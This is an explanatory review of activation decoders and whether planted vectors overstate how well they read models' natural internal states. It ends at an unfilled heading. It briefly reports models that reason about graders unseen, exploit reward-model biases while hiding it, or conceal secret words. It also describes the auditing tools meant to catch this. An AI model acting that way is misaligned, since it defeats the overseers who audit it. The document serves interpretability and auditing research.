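# Are natural internal states harder for activation decoders to read than planted ones? Distributed, superposed and nonlinear representations

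## Activation decoders, planted vectors and three ways a state can be encoded

An activation decoder is a language model that takes another language model's internal activations as input and produces text about what they encode. Researchers build such decoders mainly to audit models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions cases from the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in which decoder output suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. Such a description is hard to check because nobody has an independent list of what the model's state contained. Testers therefore often plant a known vector by adding it to the activations, then check whether the decoder names it. A state that the model forms by itself may instead be spread over several features, overlap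 with other states, or lie on a curve.

### Activations and features

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Below, "activation" means the vector in that stream at one token position and one layer.

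Most work on activations assumes that the meaningful units are directions in activation space rather than single numbers. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is French". In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature i has a direction W_i and a strength x_i, and an activation that carries several features is the sum of their directions weighted by their strengths, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. If "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "question" has the direction (0, 1), the activation (3, 0.5) represents text that is strongly French and slightly question-like. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations, recovers these strengths by multiplying each number in the activation by a learned weight and adding the results.

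This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that it holds or fails for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, rather than for models in general. They count a feature as linearly represented in such a setting if some linear readout predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. They also distinguish between a feature being readable from the activation and the model using it, which are easy to confuse when a probe succeeds.

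### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders that answer arbitrary questions about activations. Using one takes two runs. In the first, the target model (the one under study) reads some text, and the experimenter saves its activations at one or more tokens. In the second, the oracle reads a prompt of its own, which gives the layer number, then a row of placeholder tokens, one for each saved activation, and then a question in plain English, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the code adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

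h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote length. Dividing the saved activation by ‖v‖ and multiplying it by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the vector it is added to, so that activations from any source have a size the oracle can handle. As *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, this preserves only the direction of the target's activation. The proportions between the features within an activation therefore stay the same.

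The oracle is usually a copy of the target model plus a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. Training changes only the adapter. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples that pair activations with known answers. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the place the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions built from seven classification datasets, covering topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 concern the system prompt, the standing instructions for how an assistant should behave. The activations come from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth.

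All of these are natural activations, with nothing added to them. The answers are facts about the text that the target model read, so researchers could obtain them without looking inside the model, but could not have verified an answer about a state that left no trace in the text.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, gets by without answers altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair two models that both start as copies of the target. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor, cut off at the layer the activation came from, sees only that description and has to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average squared distance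 between the two:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, AR(z) is the vector the reconstructor produces from that text, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation most closely. Without preliminary fine-tuning, the pair trains badly and the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both on text summaries written by another model. They also add a penalty during reinforcement learning that helps keep the descriptions readable.

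They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and reconstructions miss by 0.15 on average, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone bring an NLA to about 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning brings it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

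The FVE measures how useful a description is for rebuilding a vector, not whether the description is true. The loss doesn't require the text's meaning to relate to the activation, so a false sentence that helps the reconstructor can score as well as a true one. One of the main uses of NLAs is to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no ground truth for this use, so they can only check that the readings rise and fall where one would expect.

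### Planted vectors

A planted vector supplies the missing ground truth. The standard recipe comes from Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who calls the technique concept injection. Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about {word}" for each of 50 words and recorded the activation just before the model's reply. From the activation for one word, Lindsey subtracted the mean activation for other words:

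v = (activation for the concept) − (mean activation for other concepts)

Whatever all the prompts share drops out. If "bread" gives (5, 2) and the other words average (5, 0), the vector for bread is (0, 2). The experimenter then takes an unrelated text, and while the model processes it replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A common variant builds v from contrasting pairs of passages, one with the concept and one without.

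Planting a vector appeals to testers because they then know which concept the decoder should name. They can also change the vector's strength, choose the layer and token positions, and repeat the run without the vector to see how often the decoder names the concept anyway.

Bazzani and Mossing used the method to test NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They made vectors for 58 concepts from 64 passage pairs each, added them at layer 12 at every token of 48 unrelated documents, and had another language model judge whether the NLA's descriptions drifted towards the concept. Their formula is h + αmv, with v scaled to length 1 and m the median length of activations at that layer. At their usual setting, α = 1, the planted vector is therefore as long as a typical activation. If it also stands roughly at right angles to h, it makes up about half of the squared length of the sum. (Strengths do not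 compare directly between papers, since Lindsey's α multiplies a vector that has kept its own length.)

The known answer is a little less certain than it looks. A vector computed from a finite set of examples can pick up whatever else those examples have in common, so a "bread" vector may be partly a "kitchen" vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) traces this problem to superposition. A vector may also fail to carry the concept at all. Bazzani and Mossing dropped xylophones from their list because the vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. The planted state is also a single added vector only at the layer where the tester adds it. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA normally reads layer 24, twelve layers later, and the model may have turned the addition into something else by then.

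### Distributed, superposed and nonlinear encodings

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that "distributed representation", an old term in neuroscience and machine learning, has covered two separate ideas, composition and superposition. In composition, several independent features jointly represent one thing. Suppose the first of two numbers represents "red" and the second "square". A red square is then (1, 1), a red circle (1, 0) and a blue square (0, 1). Neither number is enough to identify a red square, but their sum exceeds 1.5 only for a red square, so a linear probe that receives both can identify it. Here, *distributed* refers to composition, extended to states whose parts sit at different token positions or layers. Such a state becomes hard to read when a decoder receives only some of the parts, for example one token's activation when half of the state sits at another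 token.

In superposition, a representation stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature affects the readings of the others. This effect is called interference. For example, three features in two dimensions can be placed 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is active, at strength 0.4, the activation is (0.4, 0), and reading along A correctly gives 0.4. If B is also active, at strength 1, the activation becomes (−0.1, 0.87). The reading along A is then −0.1, so a probe along that direction would indicate that A is absent even though its strength is still 0.4.

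Two dimensions exaggerate the effect. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, so each overlap is small. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), this number grows exponentially with the dimension. However, many more features may be active at once, and their leaks add up. Elhage and colleagues showed in small trained networks that superposition helps when features are sparse (rarely active), because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. When they trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important ones when all were frequently active, but stored more when they were rare.

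A state is encoded nonlinearly, in the strict sense, if no single linear readout recovers its value. Suppose the first number is 1 when the left shape is red and 0 when it is blue, the second number does the same for the right shape, and the state of interest is "the colours differ". The state is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any linear readout w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the values for the two present cases sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the values for the two absent cases. No choice of weights can therefore make both present values higher than both absent ones.

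This can happen in practice when the experimenter probes for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The model plays both sides, so a stone's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, in the same either-or pattern as the two shapes.

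Curved layouts are a milder case. Suppose spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). No single linear readout can return the season's number, 1 to 4. Spring and autumn are opposite each other, as are summer and winter, so a linear readout must give both pairs the same sum, but 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. Two linear readouts recover the position completely, and one is enough for a yes-or-no question such as whether it is spring, because the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 only in spring. Language models arrange some concepts this way, including the days of the week.

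In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah explains why this kind of curvature may matter less than it seems to. Whether features are one-dimensional is a separate question from whether they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circular feature is not one-dimensional, but it can still be linear in this sense. Each point on the circle then has its own direction, and a tester could plant "spring" like any other vector. The onion-like encodings that Lee and colleagues list for some recurrent networks, an older type of model, are a harder case because the length of a vector helps to carry the content. Doubling the length can change what the vector represents as well as how strongly it represents it.

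The three kinds of encoding do not exclude one another. Keep the circle of seasons in the first two of three numbers, and add a feature "past tense" with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and another, "plural", with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). A text about last summer gives (0, 1, 0) + (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.6, 1, 0.8). The season lies on a curve. The features need four directions and have three dimensions to share, so they interfere, and the test for spring now gives a false alarm because the first number is 0.6. "Last summer" as a whole is distributed, since it takes both the season and the tense. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the general form as

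x = φ₁(z₁) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η(ξ)

where each φ may trace a curve or a surface for one concept and η collects everything else in the activation, and uses it to recover how the model Llama 2-7b represents the release years of songs, films and books. The boundary between the categories is not sharp either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that circles like the one formed by the months can arise when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional, so the same layout may count as curved or as superposed according to which features the analyst starts from.

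These definitions don't establish what a decoder can read, because they refer to linear readouts. A decoder is a nonlinear network of many layers and may well succeed where a linear probe fails.

### Self-report and separate decoders

Experimenters have used planted vectors for two different tests, whose results are easy to confuse. Lindsey tested self-report. The model that receives the planted vector also reads an explanation of the experiment and answers whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. To succeed, it has to detect the injection before it mentions the concept, since otherwise it could infer the answer from its own words. Bazzani and Mossing tested a separate decoder. The target model processes an ordinary document and answers nothing, and a second model, trained for the purpose, receives the activation as input. The decoder may have started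 as a copy of the target, but it runs separately and does not have to detect anything unusual.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that in the open model Gemma3-27B, detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely distinct mechanisms in different layers. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, so detection also depends on what the model will say about itself. A failed self-report is therefore weak evidence that an encoding is hard to read, and a successful one is little guide to how a trained decoder would perform on the same activation. Lindsey cautions that injection puts a model in a situation it never meets in training or use, a limitation of both tests. Planting a vector gives testers a known answer to check against, but the model did not produce that state itself, so a decoder's accuracy on planted vectors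 may not predict its accuracy on natural states.

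## The case that planted vectors make decoders look too accurate

A planted vector is easier to read than many of the states a model forms by itself, for reasons that have little to do with the decoder. It is a single direction, and the experimenter usually makes it strong enough to affect what the model writes. A short phrase also describes it, because the experimenter made it from prompts about a particular word or topic. A natural state may be faint, combine several directions, or fit no short phrase. A decoder could therefore name nearly every planted concept and still miss most of what the model represents in ordinary use.

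### How interference hides a weak state

A short calculation shows how much strength matters. Suppose that an activation h in d dimensions is a sum of active features,

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

where each f is a direction of length 1 and each a is a strength. The simplest way to read feature i is to project h onto its direction, which gives

fᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ)

The first term is the strength that the reader wants, and the sum is interference. If the directions are random, each overlap fᵢ·fⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive and averages zero. Its typical size follows from symmetry. Rotate the space so that fᵢ becomes the first axis, and the overlap is simply the first coordinate of fⱼ. The squares of the d coordinates of fⱼ add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. One interfering feature therefore contributes a variance of aⱼ²/d. The directions are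 independent, so the variances add, and the interference has a standard deviation of

noise = √(Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ² / d)

With d = 4096 and 100 other active features, each at strength 1, the noise is √(100/4096) = 10/64, or about 0.16. A vector planted at strength 4 is about 26 times the noise, while a natural state at strength 0.3 is about twice the noise.

Whether a signal of twice the noise is enough depends on the question. If the noise follows a bell curve, someone who checks only for this feature and answers yes whenever the reading exceeds 0.15 would be wrong about 17% of the time. Asking what the activation contains is harder, because it requires picking this feature out from all the model's features. If 10,000 others are inactive, around 270 of them will read above 0.3 by chance, and the 100 strong features will read higher still. The vector at strength 4 avoids both problems because it gives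 the highest reading of all. The weak state also makes up less than a thousandth of the activation's squared length, so an NLA would lose almost no reward by leaving it out of a description.

Strength 4 is low compared with the strengths used in actual tests. Bazzani and Mossing usually plant a vector as long as a typical activation. In this example, that vector would have a length of about 10, making it 64 times as large as the noise.

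Rescaling the activation, as an activation oracle does, doesn't make the weak state easier to read, because changing the length scales the signal and the interference by the same factor (*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, 2026). But Karvonen and colleagues also designed their oracles to accept single feature vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. A single feature vector has no interference, and rescaling makes a feature that was faint in the original activation as strong as any other. Naming such a vector correctly shows that an oracle can name a direction, but not that it can find the direction in a mixture.

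The ratios of 26 and 2 are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many features are active in a real activation or how strong they are. The assumption of random directions is less of a weakness than it seems, because even an ideal arrangement would not remove the interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical result that the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions this is 0.015, about the same as the typical overlap between random directions. The paper's proofs also give the same noise formula for fixed, evenly spread directions if the set of active features is random.

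Independence is the riskier assumption. Related features tend to be active together, and their overlaps may have the same sign. Ten active features at strength 1 that each overlap by 0.1 with the feature of interest shift its reading by 1, which is more than three times the strength of the weak state, and this error does not average out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that a readout that projects onto every direction and applies a threshold can recover nearly all random sets of active features up to a size of order d/log n. The limit falls to order √d if the readout must work for every possible set, or about 32 features in 4,096 dimensions when all the overlaps are equally large. Even these guarantees do not cover a weak state, because they allow only strengths of 0 and 1 in order to exclude small non-zero values.

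### What a reader that knows the features can recover

The calculation so far applies to a reader that only projects onto one direction. A reader that uses all the directions can do better. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, A at strength 0.4 and B at strength 1 gave the activation (−0.1, 0.87), and the reading along A was −0.1. Suppose the reader is given all three directions and two constraints: at most two features are active, and strengths are never negative. It can then test each pair. B and C fit the activation only if C has strength −0.4, and A and C fit only if both are negative. That leaves the correct answer, A at 0.4 and B at 1. This method, called sparse recovery, uses the fact that few features are active to work out which ones they are.

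Trying every combination is infeasible with thousands of features. Instead, of all the sets of strengths that reproduce the activation, the reader can choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which a computer can find efficiently. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the standard theorem that this choice is exactly right for any s active features if the directions roughly preserve lengths. This means that the squared length of every combination of up to 2s features must lie within a factor of 1 ± δ of the sum of their squared strengths, with δ below 1/√2. Random directions very probably meet this condition once d exceeds some constant times s·log(n/s). For 101 active features out of 100,000, s·log(n/s) is about 700, well below 4,096.

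The recovered strengths are exact, so a state at strength 0.3 is recovered as accurately as a vector at strength 4. Interference alone therefore cannot establish that natural states are unreadable. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that sparse recovery can be possible even when a particular linear readout fails.

The theorem has two demanding conditions. First, the activation must contain only the known features. Any other content acts as noise that the reader cannot subtract, and it takes much less noise to obscure a state at 0.3 than to affect a vector at 4. Second, the reader must know the dictionary, the full list of feature directions, which a trained network does not come with. Researchers can try to learn the dictionary from recorded activations, but Levine notes that the guarantees for this assume features occur in well-spread combinations,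 whereas real features tend to occur together.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that sparse recovery depends heavily on its dictionary, the set of feature directions it uses, in experiments where the true features were known. With 10,000 features, linear probes scored below 0.1 on a measure of agreement with the true features, even though they were trained with the true values. Sparse recovery scored at least 0.83 with the true directions, but lost its advantage over the probes with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. Older methods of dictionary learning beat linear probes when they worked, but they worked only up to about 1,000 features.

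The argument from interference therefore depends on whether a decoder learns something equivalent to the dictionary during training. If it does, it may be able to read a faint natural state. But tests with planted vectors will overstate the accuracy of a decoder that does little more than respond to the strongest directions.

### Planted concepts that models fail to name

Strength, a single direction and a name are not enough for a model to name planted concepts reliably. In Lindsey's concept-injection experiments, where a model reports on a vector planted in its own activations, models usually failed. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and only at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, success peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers. When Lindsey injected the vector later than that, the model sometimes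 mentioned the concept without first reporting an injected thought. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Raising the strength further doesn't solve the problem, because strong enough injections made the model's answers to control questions incoherent. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", although it had some success in every category of concept.

Lindsey also injected random vectors. The model detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. (With nothing injected, the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.) By the interference calculation, a random vector should stand out at least as clearly as a concept vector of the same length. Detection therefore depends on more than strength, and evidently also on whether the model uses the vector's direction. This gives a natural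 state an advantage over a random vector, because a natural state lies along directions that the model itself produces.

At strength 4, the model detected reversed concept vectors, which point away from the concept, about as often as ordinary ones. But the words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these words up, but could not be sure, because nobody knows what a reversed vector means. A tester who finds an unfamiliar direction in a natural activation also has no known meaning to check the decoder's answer against.

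Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a natural state. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and added no vector. The activations on the copied sentence aligned more closely with the concept vector for that word than with the vectors for other words, particularly at certain tokens. When the models were told not to think about the word, the alignment was weaker but still above the baseline. The direction that a tester would plant for "aquariums" can therefore also appear when the model forms the state itself, but its strength varies from token to token. The experiment did not test whether a decoder could name the word.

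Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B an easier task, picking the planted concept from a list of nine. They added the concept's vector at layers 21 to 42 (of 64) while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it and asked for the concept's number in the list. They read the probabilities of the digits from layer 62 instead of taking the model's final answer, because the signal drops sharply in the last few layers. They repeated each trial with five different orderings of the list, so that a preference for certain positions could not explain the result.

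The test's score was mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the planted concept. With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect score is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and choices unrelated to the concept score 0. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, roughly like narrowing nine candidates down to three. With a prompt that described the injection accurately, the score was 0.61 bits, or 1.05 when the model also read a document arguing that models can introspect.

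The results behind the best score varied widely by concept. Qwen identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had checked beforehand that each vector could make the model talk about its concept, so the cat vector could make Qwen write about cats even though Qwen never picked cats from the list. Both missed concepts are concrete objects, which fits Lindsey's better results for abstract nouns, but nine hand-picked concepts are not a systematic sample.

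These rates come from self-reports and don't carry over to separate decoders. But they are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that planted vectors are inherently easy to read. They are also a reason to be wary of averages. If success can range from 0 to 99.9% across one list of nine concepts, a tester's choice of concepts may affect the overall score as much as the decoder's quality.

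### How clearly natural concepts stand out

The strength of 0.3 in the interference calculation was an assumption. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured how clearly concepts stand out in natural activations. For each concept, they computed a direction and scored every token by projecting its activation onto that direction. They compared the scores of in-concept tokens, which are labeled with the concept, with those of tokens from inputs where the concept was absent. They set the threshold at the 98th percentile of the second group's scores, which only 2% of those tokens exceed.

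On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labels for surfaces and materials, only about 40% of in-concept activations cleared the bar on average, even at the best layer. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of the same width, this would correspond to a signal about 1.8 times the noise, close to the ratio for the weak state above. A vector planted at strength 4 would clear the bar almost every time. The 40% comes from images, whereas activation decoders mostly deal with text, but Goldberg and colleagues report generally lower fractions on their text datasets of student essays, software reviews and passages labelled for emotions.

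The scores did not follow bell curves of the same width. A small share of in-concept tokens scored far higher than the rest, and most photographs that contained a concept had at least one token above the bar. Detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10% of in-concept activations exceeded. Goldberg and colleagues tested detectors on the emotion dataset with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and scored them by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. A detector that used only the highest-scoring token reached 0.45, compared with 0.28 for averaging all tokens and 0.19 for using a random token.

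A natural concept is thus often strong at a few tokens rather than faint everywhere, so a decoder's success may depend on which token it receives. When the tester adds a planted vector at every token, as Bazzani and Mossing did, the choice of token no longer matters.

However, low scores don't necessarily mean that a concept is hard to read. Text labels cover whole passages, and a passage labelled as joyful contains words like "the", whose activations may not represent joy, in which case a low score is correct. The scores also come from projection, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how well a decoder that can subtract interference would perform.

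### Behaviours that one direction captures poorly

Some natural states may have no single direction worth planting. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied steering, which adds a vector to activations, as planting does, but to change the model's answers. The thesis covers 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun recorded Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations on 250 questions, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. On average over the sets, adding the vector made the matching answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

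Two properties of the activations predicted which vectors would be unreliable. One was disagreement in direction: in the unreliable sets, the differences for individual questions pointed in scattered directions, some at right angles to their average. The other was poor separation between matching and opposite answers along the steering vector. Braun measured this as

separation = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2)

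which is a ratio of signal to noise, much like the one in the interference calculation. In the least steerable sets the two groups overlapped considerably. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where one direction is a poor approximation to the way the model represents the behaviour. Different ways of prompting for the same behaviour also produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), although the vectors steered about equally well. A tester who plants one of them is testing only one of several possible directions.

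A state may be readable even if steering fails to change the model's answer. Braun trained linear classifiers to tell the two groups apart and found directions with little or no overlap, even for the least steerable sets. The information might therefore be easy to read along a direction other than the steering vector. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and in this model's 4,096 dimensions some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly.

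The thesis matters for planted vectors mainly because testers choose which concepts to plant. They check that each vector makes the model talk about its concept, which is why Bazzani and Mossing left out xylophones. These checks tend to remove concepts that one direction captures badly, but the model still forms states of that kind. Suppose one direction captures 60 of 100 natural states well, and a decoder names 90% of those but only 30% of the other 40. A test using only the first 60 would show 90% accuracy, whereas the decoder's accuracy over all 100 is 66%.

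## The case that decoders trained on natural activations can cope

The interference calculation was for a reader that only projects an activation onto one direction. A decoder is a full language model, with dozens of layers between the activation and the answer. It usually starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it inherits the weights of later layers that already have to pick weak and overlapping features out of these activations to predict the next token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that NLAs depend on this. They enlarge each activation before inserting it into the verbalizer, and they guess that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches the depth where the copied weights normally process such activations.

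Training gives a decoder practice on mixtures, because almost all of its training activations come from ordinary text, where many features are active at different strengths. A planted vector may therefore be the less familiar input. In the earlier example, each of the 100 active features contributed a vector a tenth as long as the activation, whereas Bazzani and Mossing usually plant a vector as long as a whole activation. Networks often behave erratically on inputs far outside the range of their training data, so a test with planted vectors could understate how well a decoder reads natural states.

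### What a nonlinear reader can recover

"The colours differ" was the state that no linear readout could recover. A network with two simple units recovers it:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

This gives 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the colours differ, and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The same kind of computation can remove interference. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the readings along A, B and C are −0.1, 0.8 and −0.7. Subtracting the lowest reading from the other two and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.4 for A and 1 for B, which are the true strengths. The rule works whenever at most two features are active and no strength is negative. Finding the lowest of three numbers is a nonlinear operation that a small network can do. Nobody has shown that a trained decoder contains such a rule for thousands of features.

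Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that linear probes and sparse autoencoders rely on linear representations and may miss information that a model stores nonlinearly, whereas an NLA may in principle reach it. They also concede that a verbalizer could make inferences beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there. A probe presumably has less room to do this, because it lacks the extra computation that may let an NLA read nonlinear information. For example, a decoder that receives the colours of both shapes can work out that they differ, and may report this even if the target model never compared them.

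Their auditing experiment shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. An AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 misbehaved. Researchers had trained this version on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and had then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it did so. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text as the NLA did not help. Nonlinear storage need not be the reason, because agents in earlier work had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents. The NLA had also started from the misbehaving model's weights, so when it sometimes named the Oxford study, the name could have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than from the activation.

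### Natural activations with known answers

Reconstruction is the broadest evidence that decoders can handle mixtures. An NLA's descriptions carry most of the variation in natural activations, with a final FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, but the missing 20 to 40% could include a great many faint states. Further training closes that gap slowly because FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, with each doubling adding about the same amount.

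Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests for which they could work out in advance what the activation should encode. One is a set of classification questions. In another, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions with one option marked in each, and the description has to reveal whether the marked options are correct. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability was there before reinforcement learning began. It may still get some questions wrong because the activation lacks the information, the test is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use these tests only to compare NLAs with each other, because a language model that could read the input text would probably do well on all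 five, and a decoder might pass by reconstructing that text.

A decoder could answer many classification questions from the general topic alone. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore used pairs of similar texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model saw only an NLA's description and had to say who lent the book. When the NLA had only supervised training, the judge typically gave the right answer 1.8 to 3 times as much probability with the matching description as with the description of the other text. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, this ratio rose to between 3.3 and 11. The ratio can also rise because the mismatched description becomes more misleading, but in either case the descriptions carry more about who did what, which is a composed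 state because it depends on the roles as well as the names and the verb.

The best evidence on natural states comes from information that the target model cannot report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing chose three attributes of a text's author or origin: a blogger's age group, the era of a piece of prose, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Then they asked Qwen3-8B for the attribute in 32 wordings, once with the document and once with NLA descriptions of a few activations from that document. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. This is hard to explain if the descriptions only rebuild the text, because Qwen did worse with the text itself.

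Qwen may not have worked out the attribute itself. Before reinforcement learning, the NLA was trained on notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 about which features of a text matter for predicting the next word. The verbalizer may have learned from these notes to infer an author's background from cues that Qwen represents but does not connect. Qwen also received 32 to 64 descriptions per document, so it could still pick up an attribute that only some of them mentioned.

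### Secrets that training put into a model

Experimenters can also get a known answer without planting a vector by training a secret into the target model. They still choose the secret, but they add nothing to the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on such models, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best rival method that uses the model's internals. In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such rival.

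The oracles did worse on facts about fictional people. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented characters, gave them only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with it. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The low scores may be weak evidence about decoding, because a model that has just read a name may not have retrieved the person's favourite food. On a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%.

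NLAs also work on fine-tuned models they were not trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged NLAs to twelve secret-word models and found that the NLA output stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. These rates can't be compared with the oracle's 21%, which is a share of answers, not token positions.

Low accuracy in such tests doesn't always mean that the decoder failed to read the activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested four oracles on the secret-word task in two ways, with 6,000 samples each. The oracle either wrote its answer freely or had to choose among the 20 possible words, with the experimenters comparing the probabilities it gave to each word. Random guessing among the 20 words would be right 5% of the time.

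| Oracle | Correct when writing freely | Correct when choosing among 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Nearly all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the same oracle picked the right word from the list. It had extracted enough from the activation to tell the words apart, but in a free answer a generic word was more probable than the secret one. Picking from a list is easier, though, and auditors don't have a list if they don't know what a model is hiding.

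### Are planted vectors the unfamiliar input?

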